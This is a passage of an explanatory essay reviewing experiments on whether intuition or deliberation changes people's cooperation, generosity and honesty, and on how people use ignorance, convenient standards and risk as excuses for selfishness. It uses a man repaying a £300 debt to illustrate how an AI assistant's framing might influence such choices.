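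*The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal, 2019) tested the prediction about trust in two studies with 1,066 people. In the first, 287 people at a university in Colombia wrote about a time when trusting others had gone well or badly, and then played the public goods game with a time limit. If trusting people have more cooperative intuitions, time pressure should have made the most difference to those who had written about a good experience. It made no detectable difference to either group. As in the earlier experiments, an effect appeared only when the researchers excluded people who had missed the limits, and only 26% of those under time pressure had met their limit.

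Misunderstanding could also hide the effect, because a player who wrongly thinks that contributing everything earns the most money might contribute more after thinking, for selfish reasons. Bouwmeester and colleagues checked this by analyzing only the 2,304 people who correctly said which contributions would earn the most for themselves and for the group. The difference between the time limits was still close to zero, at −0.64 points.

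### Paying people to meet the deadline

A better test would get nearly everyone to follow the time limits, so that it hardly mattered whether researchers excluded those who didn't. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, managed this in an online experiment with 935 people in the UK. Participants first practised using the slider for choosing a contribution, and were then told they would earn nothing from the game if they broke the time limit. About 90% of those under time pressure met the deadline, and 92.7% of those told to wait did so for long enough. People under time pressure took 6.9 seconds on average to decide, compared with 32.9 seconds for those told to wait.

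Participants also received one of three sets of instructions. The first was the short version from the original online study. The second was a long version with formulas and numerical examples, a style economists often use. The third replaced the calculations with an interactive calculator that let people try different contributions and see what everyone would earn. The researchers expected time pressure to increase cooperation with the short instructions and the calculator, but not with the long instructions, which might put everyone in an analytical frame of mind.

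With the short instructions, people under time pressure contributed 7.44 points more than people who had to wait. Excluding those who broke the time limits reduced the difference only slightly, to 7.12 points. The difference was 4.75 points with the calculator and −0.49 with the long instructions. Only the result for the short instructions was statistically significant on its own.

This is the best evidence that time pressure can increase cooperation, because it comes from an independent team and largely avoids the argument over late responders. It is still not very strong. Only 314 people received the short instructions, and the confidence interval for their result included zero (−0.22 to 15.10 points), so the result was statistically significant only in a test that compared the rank order of contributions instead of their averages. The average across all three sets of instructions is about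 4 points, with a range of roughly −0.4 to 8.3.

Isler and colleagues also found that the effect with short instructions was clearest among people who understood the game. That makes sense if deliberation makes people selfish by helping them notice that they earn more by being selfish. But in the larger replication, understanding the game made no difference.

The longer instructions made people worse at understanding the choice. Only 31.8% of people who read the long version understood both how to earn the most for themselves and how to earn the most for the group, compared with 43.3% for the short version and 51.4% for the calculator. The long instructions were abstract and rather mathematical, so the result may not apply to explanations in general, but it is a reason to check whether people understand a detailed answer before assuming that it helped them reason.

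### Combining 82 experiments

*The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, including everyone assigned to each condition. It covered only games in which players choose at the same time and interact once. Tinghög was among the researchers, so both this meta-analysis and Rand's involved people who had already taken a position in the dispute.

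Encouraging intuition increased cooperation by 2.19 percentage points on average, and this was statistically significant (p = 0.005). On the same scale, the average in Rand's 2016 meta-analysis had been about 6 points without the people who broke the rules, and about 4 points with them. But the experiments disagreed with one another far more than chance would explain, with results ranging from −9 to 32 points. Kvarven and colleagues therefore compared the different methods of encouraging intuition. Their statistical model implies these average effects:

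| How researchers encouraged intuition | Increase in cooperation |
|---|---|
| Telling people to rely on emotion over reason | 15.5 points |
| Other instructions or prompts | 3.2 points |
| Asking people to recall a past experience | 1.8 points |
| Giving them another mental task while they decided | 1.3 points |
| Time pressure | 0.6 points |
| Tiring them with a demanding task beforehand | 0.4 points |

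Only the instruction to rely on emotion had a clear effect, and the evidence for it came from six experiments with about 7% of the participants. Without those six, the overall effect fell to 1 point (p = 0.076), and most of the unexplained variation between experiments disappeared. If the true effect were zero, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about 7.6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence for a small effect, and it doesn't prove that there is none. In the preregistered studies alone, the estimate was 0.79 points, which was also not statistically significant.

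Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, responded to an early version of this work with a meta-analysis of 91 experiments. As Kvarven and colleagues describe his reply, Rand objected that they had left out games in which players move one after another, and he suggested that poor compliance and poor understanding explained many of the null results. When Kvarven and colleagues added the sequential games, the effect without the emotion experiments was still small and not significant. They also tested whether experiments with higher compliance found larger effects, as they should have if broken time limits were hiding a real effect, but found no clear relationship.

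Kvarven and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the people who had followed the instructions, and found a significant effect even without the emotion experiments. That effect could be real, but the kind of sorting shown in the example above could also produce it. They found evidence of such sorting in data from one of Rand's earlier papers, where the people who complied differed from those who didn't. The analyses that include everyone are therefore the safer guide in this dispute, though they may understate the effect somewhat.

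### How many people a convincing test would need

With an effect of 1 percentage point, a player with $4 would contribute 4 cents more. An effect this small is very hard to detect because contributions vary so much from person to person. Kvarven and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is realistic for a game in which many people give everything and many others give nothing.

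Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The effect then has to be about 2.8 times as large as the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two groups would vary by chance. With n people in each group, the standard error is

40 × √(2 ÷ n).

For an effect of 1 point, the number of people needed in each group is therefore

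n = 2 × (2.8 × 40 ÷ 1)² = 25,088,

or 50,176 people in total. The number falls with the square of the effect, so an effect of 1.8 points, the largest that Kvarven and colleagues found in their checks without the emotion experiments, would need 15,486 people.

By the same formula, an experiment with 3,596 people, the size of the 21-laboratory replication, could reliably detect an effect of about 3.7 points, while one with 300 people could reliably detect only effects of about 13 points or more. If the true effect is 1 point, a 300-person experiment would give a statistically significant result only if the measured difference were at least about 9 points, nine times the true effect. This is a reason to be cautious about the 7.44-point result from Isler and colleagues, however well they designed the experiment.

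### Listening to the heart or the brain

The six experiments with emotion instructions are the main exception to these small effects. Telling people to use their emotions may be a better way to get them to decide intuitively, but Kvarven and colleagues think it more likely that participants took the instruction as a hint. "Use your heart" sounds like a request to be kind, and "use your brain" sounds like advice to work out what you will gain and avoid being taken for a fool. A ten-second deadline gives no such hint, because participants who guess that the study is about speed still don't know how the researchers expect people to behave.

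Manja Gärtner and colleagues, including Tinghög, later tested these instructions on 1,828 people representative of the Swedish population, in an experiment described in *Asking people to use "your heart, rather than your brain" increases prosocial behaviors* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022). They told some participants to rely on their heart rather than their brain and others to do the reverse. A control group received neither instruction, so the researchers could see whether the heart instruction raised prosocial behaviour or the brain instruction lowered it.

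Participants then made several incentivised choices. People given the heart instruction behaved more prosocially than people given the brain instruction in the prisoner's dilemma (a two-player social dilemma), in a game about trusting another player with money, and when giving to a person or a charity. The brain instruction reduced prosocial behaviour more than the heart instruction increased it.

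This could mean that people are fairly cooperative by default and that reasoning makes them more selfish, which is the social heuristics hypothesis. It could equally mean that people understand "use your brain" as "look after yourself". The control group shows the direction of the change but not its cause. The researchers also used a short puzzle to measure whether each person tended to think intuitively or deliberatively. This tendency didn't predict prosocial behaviour, and the instructions didn't affect intuitive and deliberative people in systematically different ways. These results don't support the explanation based on thinking style, though a single puzzle is a crude measure.

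Researchers could separate the explanations by asking people to reason carefully about what would be best for the whole group. These people should still contribute less than people who decide on instinct if reasoning itself makes people selfish, but more if people were responding to a hint.

A possible hint matters for AI whichever explanation is right. An assistant that tells the man to "look at this rationally" could inadvertently suggest that the sensible thing is to protect his own money. He might then keep the £300 because of that wording, before the assistant has given him any arguments.

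*The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2019, last revised in 2023), a review and meta-analysis, looks beyond cooperation. It examines which social decisions depend on intuition and which on deliberation, and proposes that people have internalised heuristics for self-preservation. None of the individual experiments described here had close to the 50,000 participants needed to detect a 1-point effect, so time to think could still have a very small effect on cooperation.

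### What a time limit can show about assisted reasoning

These experiments are most informative about an assistant that only asks the user to slow down. The evidence suggests that a few extra seconds of thought have little effect on cooperation on average, at least when people are dividing small sums with anonymous strangers. Such an assistant probably won't make people noticeably less cooperative, but there is no reason to expect it to make them more cooperative either.

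Time to think could change individual decisions a lot, in both directions, even if the average effect is near zero. Suppose a delay leads half the players to notice that they can safely keep their money, so they contribute 10 points less, while the other half start to worry about fairness and contribute 10 points more. The group average wouldn't change. Each participant in these experiments decides only once, either quickly or slowly, so researchers can't see whether a person would have chosen differently with more time. Experiments that ask the same person to decide twice can partly solve this problem.

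A time limit also doesn't control what people think about. In the experiment by Isler and colleagues, people under the forced delay had about 26 more seconds on average, which they could have spent rereading the payoff rule, imagining what the others would do or looking for an excuse. Someone who talks to an AI usually spends longer, and also receives reasons they might never have thought of. Ten arguments for keeping the money might take as long to read as ten questions about the friend's point of view, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

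The Colombian study gives some support to the idea that what people think about matters more than how long they think. People who wrote about a good experience of trusting others contributed about 8 percentage points more of their money than people who wrote about a bad one. Time pressure changed contributions by only about 2 points, in the direction opposite to what the hypothesis predicts. The trust result was only just significant, so it needs repeating. If it is replicated, the memories and comparisons that an assistant brings to mind could matter more than how long it keeps the user thinking.

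## Deliberation, giving and honesty

A contribution to a common pot is an imperfect measure of generosity, because part of it comes back to the player. The man who owes £300 won't get any of it back if he pays, so his decision is closer to giving money away. If his friend asks about the loan, he may also have to decide whether to lie. Researchers have tested how deliberation affects giving and honesty, mostly with the same methods they used for cooperation. On average, deliberation has no detectable effect on giving. The evidence on honesty is more mixed, and much of it comes from methods whose results have replicated poorly.

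### Giving money away

One meta-analysis combined 60 experiments from 22 papers, with 12,574 participants in 12 countries. Participants played the dictator game, in which they decided how much real money to give to another person or a charity. The experimenters encouraged intuition through time pressure, prompts, tiring tasks or cognitive load. Cognitive load means occupying part of a person's mind with another task; for example, some participants had to remember a seven-digit number while deciding how much to give, and others only a three-digit number.

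Encouraging intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.070 to 0.041. The standard deviation in these games is often about a quarter of the money, so a person dividing $10 would give about 4 cents less when encouraged to decide intuitively, with an interval from about 18 cents less to 10 cents more. None of the four methods of encouraging intuition had a clear effect on its own.

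Thirteen of the 60 experiments found a statistically significant effect, with intuition reducing giving in eight and increasing it in five. If intuition had no effect, we would expect only about three significant results by chance. The researchers think the conflicting results are probably false positives, which is plausible if some teams tried several analyses or didn't publish weak results. Intuition could also make people more generous in some situations and less generous in others. But the size of the stakes, the country, the type of participant and whether the money went to a charity didn't explain the differences between experiments.

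The wording of the choice might matter. In eight experiments, participants decided how much to take from money that already belonged to the other person. Intuition seemed to favour generosity more in these than in ordinary giving experiments, perhaps because leaving money where it is feels like the obvious choice. The difference was significant in only one of three analyses, so it needs a proper test. If it is real, the man's first reaction could depend on whether he thinks of the £300 as his money or his friend's, and an assistant could suggest either view by how it phrases a question.

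### Do women and men differ?

An average near zero could also hide opposite effects in different groups of people. In *Social Heuristics and Social Roles*, Rand, Brescoll and colleagues (2016) proposed that intuition makes women, but not men, more generous. They reasoned that other people expect women to be unselfish and penalise them more for falling short, so giving becomes a habit for women. In their combined analysis of 22 experiments with 4,366 participants, encouraging intuition increased women's giving by 3.8 percentage points and reduced men's by 2.0 points, although the result for men was just short of statistical significance. They included every relevant experiment they had run themselves, even failed pilots, which reduces the risk of publication bias.

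The later meta-analysis repeated this comparison with 50 experiments and 10,728 people, and found almost no effect on women (−0.008 standard deviations). Men gave slightly less when researchers encouraged intuition (−0.079, or about 2% of the money), but the difference between men and women was not significant. The effect on women reappeared in the older experiments alone, but was slightly reversed in the 32 experiments that had not been available to Rand and colleagues. Rand and colleagues seem to have described their data accurately, but the pattern was probably a coincidence.

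### Is choosing between generosity and self-interest tiring?

The researchers who conducted the larger meta-analysis also ran an experiment that didn't depend on which choice was intuitive. If intuition and deliberation favour different choices, a person has to use self-control to settle the conflict, whichever one favours the selfish choice. That effort should leave less self-control for the next task.

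At the University of Nottingham, 99 people made 16 choices that set their own interest against someone else's, such as £8 each or £12 for themselves and nothing for the other person. Another 99 people made choices without this conflict, such as £12 for themselves and £8 for the other person, or £8 for themselves and nothing for the other. Everyone then spent five minutes on the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another (such as "red" in blue letters) and have to report the colour of the letters.

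People who had faced the conflict gave 146 correct answers on average, compared with 149 for the others, a difference that was not significant. This is fairly weak evidence that there was no conflict between two systems, because the experiment could reliably detect only effects about twice as large as the one it measured. It also relied on the idea that self-control runs down with use, and studies of that idea have often failed to replicate.

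### Asking the same person twice

A more direct way to find out whether deliberation changes decisions is to ask people to decide before and after they have had time to think. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021), in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, did this in seven studies. In the first, 112 students in Budapest played a dictator game in which each round went as follows:

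1. The student saw a grid of nine squares for two seconds and memorised which four contained crosses.
2. Two ways of dividing 100 points appeared, such as keeping 61 and giving 39, or keeping 51 and giving 49. Each point was worth about one cent. The student had four seconds to choose the first answer that came to mind, while still remembering the crosses.
3. The student rated how hard the choice had been and picked out the correct grid from four possibilities.
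4. The same two divisions appeared again, and the student gave a final answer with no time limit or memory task.

The researchers based the deadline on how long other people took just to read the options, an average of 3.4 seconds. They intended the memory task to prevent any deliberation in the remaining time. They discarded rounds in which the student missed the deadline or chose the wrong grid.

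The second study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Bago and colleagues counted rejecting an unfair offer as prosocial, because the player pays to punish someone else's selfishness. The third study used a two-player public goods game. Participants in all three made eight decisions in which the selfish and prosocial choices conflicted, and these are the shares of those decisions that changed:

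| Game | Kept the first answer | Changed to the selfish choice | Changed to the prosocial choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 82.4% | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| Ultimatum game | 85.6% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| Public goods game | 83.3% | 10.6% | 6.1% |

(The article gives 8.8% for changes to the prosocial choice in the dictator game, but its other figures imply 10.0%.)

People kept their first answer about five times out of six, and the changes went in both directions. In the public goods game, 10.6% of decisions became selfish and 6.1% became cooperative, a net shift of only 4.5 percentage points towards selfishness. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts a shift in this direction. The opposing changes also help explain why experiments with time limits find such small effects on cooperation, since those experiments can measure only the net change. In the dictator game, the net change was slightly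 towards generosity.

The students don't seem to have given random first answers, which could have made the results misleading. In some rounds of the dictator game, the fairer division also gave them more money, and they chose it 77% of the time even under pressure. They could also have repeated their first answer to look consistent, so the researchers asked separate groups to answer only once, without a time limit. In the dictator game, 43.4% of these answers were selfish, compared with 50.4% of the final answers in the main study. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the share of decisions that changed in either direction, so some people may well have kept a first answer that they would not have chosen if they had thought first.

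A bigger problem is that people with unlimited time used little of it. Those who answered the dictator game only once took about 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for a first answer under pressure. The last four studies therefore made participants wait at least ten seconds before their final answer, and three of them also used shorter deadlines and a harder memory task. Changes were still uncommon. Between 6% and 25% of final selfish answers had started as prosocial, and between 20% and 28% of final prosocial answers had started as selfish.

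Given these results, it is unlikely that the averages are near zero because many people changed their minds in opposite directions. But the participants received no new information in those ten seconds, and Bago and colleagues note that extra information, such as another player's reputation or a message from them, could change decisions. In the first four studies, people found the initial choice harder when they went on to change it. Someone who is already torn about a debt may therefore be easier to influence than these averages suggest.

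### Does honesty take time?

In 2012, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer argued that people's first impulse is to serve themselves, and that they are honest only when they have time to think and no good excuse to lie. In their die-roll experiment, people cheated more under time pressure. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues failed to reproduce this effect in preregistered replications published in 2020. There is also an argument that distracted or hurried people should be more honest, because they already know the truth, while a lie takes some effort to construct.

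In *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019), Köbis and others tried to reconcile the two views with meta-analyses that compared experiments by who was harmed. The victim in most laboratory cheating is abstract, such as the experimenter's budget. In other experiments, a lie takes money from another participant. When the victim was abstract, encouraging intuition led more people to lie, with a log odds ratio of 0.38. For example, if 30% of people lied after deliberating, about 39% would lie when relying on intuition. People also told bigger lies, by 0.26 standard deviations. When the victim was a particular person, encouraging intuition had no significant effect.

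This makes some sense, since a quick thought of the person who will lose money could restrain someone in a way that the thought of a research budget doesn't. It would also suggest that an assistant should remind the man of his friend instead of discussing debts in general. But many of the experiments tired people out beforehand or primed them with words and memories, and these methods are central to psychology's replication problems. The true effect is also probably smaller than 0.26, given the publication bias in dishonesty research.

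In *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly in a preregistered experiment with 764 people in China. Participants rolled three virtual dice on their phones and reported the first number, earning one yuan for each point. The program never showed a six on the first roll, so everyone could gain by lying, and the researchers could see who had lied. Half of the participants had 13 seconds to roll and report, and the other half had no time limit. The researchers told some people that they were sharing seven yuan with another participant, who would receive less if they claimed more, but this other participant did not exist.

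| Who loses from a lie | Cheated with a 13-second limit | Cheated with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Another participant | 30.9% | 29.3% |

Time pressure had no significant effect on cheating, whether or not there was a particular victim. People cheated more when another participant would lose money, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Perhaps sharing a fixed sum made the task feel like a contest, though the experiment didn't test this.

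The time limit was a fairly weak test, because people under pressure took 10.4 seconds on average and the others took only 14.1. The researchers also excluded about a third of the 1,151 people they recruited, mostly for missing data or not finishing, which raises the same selection problem as in the cooperation experiments. Even so, this experiment and the failed replications give good reason to doubt that hurrying people makes them much less honest.

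### Different people, different first impulses

Another possibility is that deliberation makes some people more honest and others less so. Speer and colleagues reported evidence for this in a 2020 brain-imaging study of cognitive control, the ability to override an impulse. They found that control increased honesty in people who tended to cheat and increased cheating in people who tended to be honest. Brain imaging is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that directly changes how much control people can use. If the finding is right, advice to "think it over" could make a habitual cheat more honest but lead someone who would otherwise have told the truth to cheat.

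*Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* (2025) found that people under time pressure concentrated more on information that suited their existing preferences. Selfish people, for example, looked more at their own payoffs. They did this less in the ultimatum game, where the other player could reject a greedy offer and leave them with nothing, than in the dictator game, where the other player could not respond.

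These inclinations could develop with age. Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, tested 537 Italian children aged 3 to 10, who had to answer within ten seconds or wait at least ten seconds. The youngest children behaved more prosocially when they answered quickly, but the gap had closed by age 9 or 10 because the children who had to wait became more prosocial with age. Quick answers did not become less prosocial overall.

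The largest effect was on honesty. In one game, a child could lie to get three sweets and leave the other player with one, or tell the truth and get the reverse. At age 3, children who had to answer quickly were about 41 percentage points less likely to lie. By age 9, the time limit made no detectable difference. Small children may need time to work out that lying would get them more sweets, which fits the idea that lying takes effort. The study wasn't preregistered, and it compared children of different ages instead of following the same children over time. Still, it suggests that the effect of deliberation depends on what a person has learned to consider.

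### Does deliberation have a moral direction?

In the final version of his meta-analysis, published in 2024, Capraro spells out the habits of self-preservation that he thinks guide intuition: people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when they might suffer for it), and dislike getting less than others. Margoni and colleagues, whose team includes Capraro, summarise what his and other meta-analyses have found about intuition in adults:

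| Decision | Effect of encouraging intuition |
|---|---|
| Cooperating in a social dilemma | Generally more cooperation |
| Giving money away | No detectable average effect |
| Trusting others and repaying trust | Inconsistent, with no detectable average effect |
| Lying at the expense of an abstract victim | More lying |
| Lying that takes mental effort to profit from | More honesty |
| Making an offer in the ultimatum game | Higher offers |
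| Receiving a low offer in the ultimatum game | More rejections |
| Harming one person directly to save several | More refusals |
| Harming one person as a side effect of saving several | No clear effect |

Self-preservation explains the ultimatum game rather well. A generous offer protects the proposer from rejection, and rejecting a low offer avoids ending up with less than the other player. It is less obvious why self-preservation would make people more willing to lie to an experimenter but no more willing to lie to another participant, unless they worry about retaliation. Capraro also developed the theory to organise existing results, so new predictions would test it better than its fit with those results.

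Some of the results in the table are uncertain too. The increase in cooperation is very small, if it exists. A separate meta-analysis of sacrificial dilemmas, with 14,003 participants, found no significant overall effect of intuition, even for dilemmas that involve harming someone directly.

Even if every result in the table held up, deliberation would not consistently make people more or less ethical. It would make them slightly less cooperative, more honest towards abstract victims, and less honest when they have to work out how to lie profitably. Capraro's theory describes what intuition favours and includes no general claim about deliberation.

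Researchers also disagree about which choices count as moral. Bago and colleagues treat rejecting a low offer as prosocial because it punishes unfairness. Margoni and colleagues treat accepting it as prosocial because both players end up with more money. If deliberation makes people accept more low offers, it makes them less prosocial by the first definition and more prosocial by the second.

Most of these experiments measure what people do, but deliberation could have more effect on how they judge themselves. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) found that cognitive load reduced moral hypocrisy, which means judging one's own wrongdoing more leniently than the same act by someone else. The proposed explanation is that people can condemn others without much thought, but need mental effort to excuse themselves.

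## Experiments on self-serving justification

If people need mental effort to excuse selfishness, a ready-made excuse should make selfishness easier. Economists and psychologists have tested this by changing which excuses people have, rather than how long they have to think, while keeping the money at stake the same. In most of these experiments, people behave more selfishly when they have an excuse, though replications have often found smaller effects.

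Excuses can work in several ways. The man who owes £300 could avoid finding out whether his friend needs the money. He could choose a convenient standard, such as counting the dinners he bought her but not the ones she bought him. Or he could convince himself of something false, such as that the money was meant as a gift. An assistant might correct the false belief but do nothing to make him find out whether she needs the money.

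### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a dictator game in which the first player, the chooser, had only two options. The payoffs came in two versions:

| | Payoffs conflict | Payoffs align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other player | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other player |
| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the other player | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other player |

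In the version where the payoffs conflict, choosing B costs the chooser $1 and gives the other player $4 more. Of the choosers who could see this, 74% picked B. Another group saw only their own payoffs and knew that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button for free to find out which version they had, but about half didn't. When the payoffs did conflict, only 37% of this group picked B. Everyone who hadn't clicked took the extra dollar, compared with a quarter of those who had.

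A chooser who doesn't click has a reasonable defence for taking the $6, since the other player gets $3 on average whichever option she picks. But her decision not to click was selfish, because clicking and then picking whichever option gave the other player $5 would have raised that average by $2 and cost her only 50 cents on average.

Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. They used the term "moral wiggle room" for the uncertainty that lets someone act selfishly and still feel fair.

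The original comparison involved only 35 people, and its result had other possible explanations. Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people may feel less responsible for failing to click than for actively refusing to look. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, addressed these by making each chooser open one of two paper folders, only one of which revealed the other player's payoffs, so both options took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that even they couldn't tell who had chosen what. Choosers still behaved more selfishly when they could stay ignorant, although only 54 students took part and half of them were recipients. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated the game with 213 people and a children's hospital as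 the recipient, and found an effect about as large as the original.

*Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), combined 56 comparisons covering 6,531 participants. Of these participants, 40% avoided the information. According to the British Psychological Society, eight of the 22 articles were unpublished, so selective publication is less of a worry than usual.

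| Study | Selfish choices when people saw the consequences | Selfish choices when people had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | 26% | 63% |
| Larson and Capra | 22% | 78% |
| Ahumada and colleagues | 17% | 55% |
| Vu and colleagues (meta-analysis) | 45% | 61% |

The meta-analysis is the best guide to the size of the effect, which is less than half of what Dana and colleagues first found.

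Some people may have stayed ignorant because they were bored or confused, a possibility Vu addresses in an essay for the psychology society SPSP. People who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to act generously than people who were given the information. If distraction explained all of the ignorance, the two groups should have behaved alike. So at least some people avoided the information on purpose, though with a gap of 7 points, distraction could still explain much of the ignorance.

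By these figures, nearly half of the people who stayed ignorant would probably have chosen generously if someone had told them the consequences. Out of 100 people, about 60 looked, and 62% of those, or 37 people, chose generously. If researchers had told all 100 the consequences, 55 would have chosen generously. The additional 18 must come from the 40 who didn't look. This rough estimate assumes that choosing to look doesn't itself make people more generous.

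It is less clear why ignorance has this effect. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) point out that the original account never specified the psychology, and they distinguish three possibilities: people may worry less about how they look to others, think that social norms are more permissive, or expect to feel less guilty. Larson and Capra made payments anonymously, so a wish to impress the researchers cannot easily explain the whole effect. This is relevant to chatbots because people talking to one in private also have no human audience, but may still want to think well of themselves.

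An assistant can easily remove this kind of excuse if it has the missing fact or asks about it. For example, it could ask the man whether his friend's circumstances have changed since she lent him the money. But it could also strengthen the excuse. If he has heard that she may lose her job and doesn't mention it, the assistant might reasonably tell him there is no hurry to repay her. He then has a seemingly independent opinion in favour of waiting, even though the assistant had even less information than he did.

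### Choosing a convenient standard

People can also know all the relevant facts and still apply a rule in whichever way suits them. In *Justified ethicality*, Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) asked participants, in a version of the die-roll task, to roll a die three times under a cup and report only the first roll, which determined their pay. The other two rolls were supposedly there to show the die was legitimate. Participants lied less when they could see only one roll.

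People who rolled three times reported numbers that looked much like the best of their three rolls. Honest reports would average 3.5, with sixes making up 17% of them, while the best of three rolls would average about 4.96, with 42% sixes. Someone who rolled a two, then a five, then a one would apparently claim the five but not a six. Shalvi and colleagues also found that people judged a lie as less unethical when they had seen the reported number on one of the extra rolls.

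Participants in this experiment knew what they had rolled first and which roll counted. They didn't avoid information or need to believe anything false. Instead, they seem to have used a looser standard of honesty, by which claiming a number they had really seen was not quite lying. But participants both rolled the extra numbers and saw them, as Bassarak and colleagues (2017) note, so the experiment can't show which of these made lying easier.

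This finding needs more caution than the results on chosen ignorance, because research on dishonesty has a poor record. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The journal PNAS retracted it in 2021, after the bloggers at Data Colada found strong evidence of fabricated data in one of the paper's experiments. The die-roll experiment doesn't depend on that paper, but it dates from the same period, before preregistration was common.

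The extra rolls could have determined the payment but didn't, and people can also imagine alternatives like these. Effron and colleagues (2024), in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, argue that imagined alternatives suit motivated reasoning even better than facts do, because they are easier to come up with, nobody can rerun history to disprove them, and more of them may support the conclusion a person wants. The man could tell himself that he would have paid at once if his friend had asked, or that she would only have spent the money on a holiday. An assistant can produce statements like these as fast as he can read them, and fact-checking won't help, because they make no claims about what actually happened.

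People can also use risk as an excuse for selfishness. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) first measured how large a donation to the American Red Cross each of 100 students valued as much as $10 for themselves. The median was $16 among the 57 students in the main analysis, which excludes another 42 who wouldn't give up $10 even for a $30 donation. The students then chose between certain payments and lotteries that might pay nothing. In some choices all the money went to the same recipient, and in others the students had to choose between money for the charity and money for themselves.

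Suppose a student is equally happy with $10 for herself or $16 for the Red Cross, and behaves like the average participant. When both options benefit the Red Cross, she treats a 95% chance of the $16 donation as worth 92% of a certain one. When the alternative is money for herself, she treats the same chance as worth only 68% of her $10, so she would take $7 for herself instead. If she had treated the risk as she did when both options benefited the Red Cross, she would have needed about $9.20 to give up the chance of a donation.

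A general dislike of risk can't explain this, because the students showed the opposite bias when the risk affected their own money. They put a higher value on a risky payment to themselves when the certain alternative was a donation. In both cases, they weighed risk in the way that favored not giving. Exley found a similar pattern in a smaller study where the money went to another participant instead of a charity.

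Ahumada and colleagues replicated only part of this. In their study, having to choose between themselves and the charity lowered the value people put on risky donations by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 9.8 in the original. The bias towards risk in their own payments was small and not statistically significant. There is therefore some support for the idea that people use risk as a reason not to give, but the bias towards risk in their own payments may not be real.

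The two studies also had different results on whether some people are habitual excuse-makers. Exley found that students who used risk as an excuse were more likely to use ignorance as one in the hidden-payoff game. Ahumada and colleagues found no such connection. Perhaps the same person makes excuses in one situation and not in another. Ahumada and colleagues also suggest that people may feel they can make only a limited number of excuses in a short time in front of the same observer. In either case, a chatbot would have difficulty identifying in advance which users will take advantage of a convenient argument.

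People may also excuse selfish choices by attributing their errors to confusion, as Exley and Kessler (2024) suggested. Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister, in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reproduced all of the results from the original data and code. This confirms the calculations, but not that a new group of people would behave the same way. If the finding holds, an assistant could help by showing people a correct calculation, because it is harder to claim confusion after reading one.

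Double standards are harder for an AI assistant to correct than ignorance, because the assistant has to notice that the person would judge the same consideration differently if it counted against him. It could ask whether a 5% risk would bother him if the money were coming to him, a consistency test of the kind Singer recommends. An assistant that lists the ways a charity might waste a donation reinforces the double standard, even if everything on the list is true.

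### Judging a case from one side

It can be hard to tell whether someone has adopted a convenient standard or a convenient belief. In the early 1990s, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and their colleagues ran experiments that measured both. Participants read the same file of evidence for a mock trial, and each negotiated a settlement on behalf of one side. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports that in a 1993 study with 160 people, those on the side claiming money put a fair settlement about $17,700 higher than their opponents did, and predicted that a judge would award about $14,500 more.

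Fairness depends partly on the standard a person applies, so two people could read the file correctly and still disagree about what is fair. But only one prediction of the judge's decision can be right, so a $14,500 gap between the two sides' predictions means that at least one side had persuaded itself of a wrong view of how the evidence would look to an outsider.

In a 1995 experiment, some pairs learned which side they were on before reading the case file, and others learned afterwards. Pairs who read the file before learning their side disagreed less, by 1.09 standard deviations on fairness and 0.93 on the judge's decision. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise when people read evidence already knowing what they want it to show. A 2019 replication found smaller but still fairly large effects of 0.65 and 0.39. Babcock and Loewenstein used this kind of bias to explain why lawsuits and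 labour disputes so often end in costly deadlock.

The man with the debt has known from the start that he owes the money, so he can't read the file before learning which side he is on. By the time he describes the loan to an assistant, he may have spent eighteen months remembering it in his favour.

People also adopt convenient beliefs about those they treat badly. Ahumada and colleagues repeated a 2015 experiment by Di Tella and others in which two players each held ten tokens. One player, the allocator, could move tokens between the two accounts. The other, the partner, could secretly accept a $5 bribe that cut the value of everyone's tokens from $1.50 to 50 cents. Some allocators could take up to eight tokens from their partner and others only two. The partner didn't know which limit applied, so the limit was no evidence about the partner's honesty.

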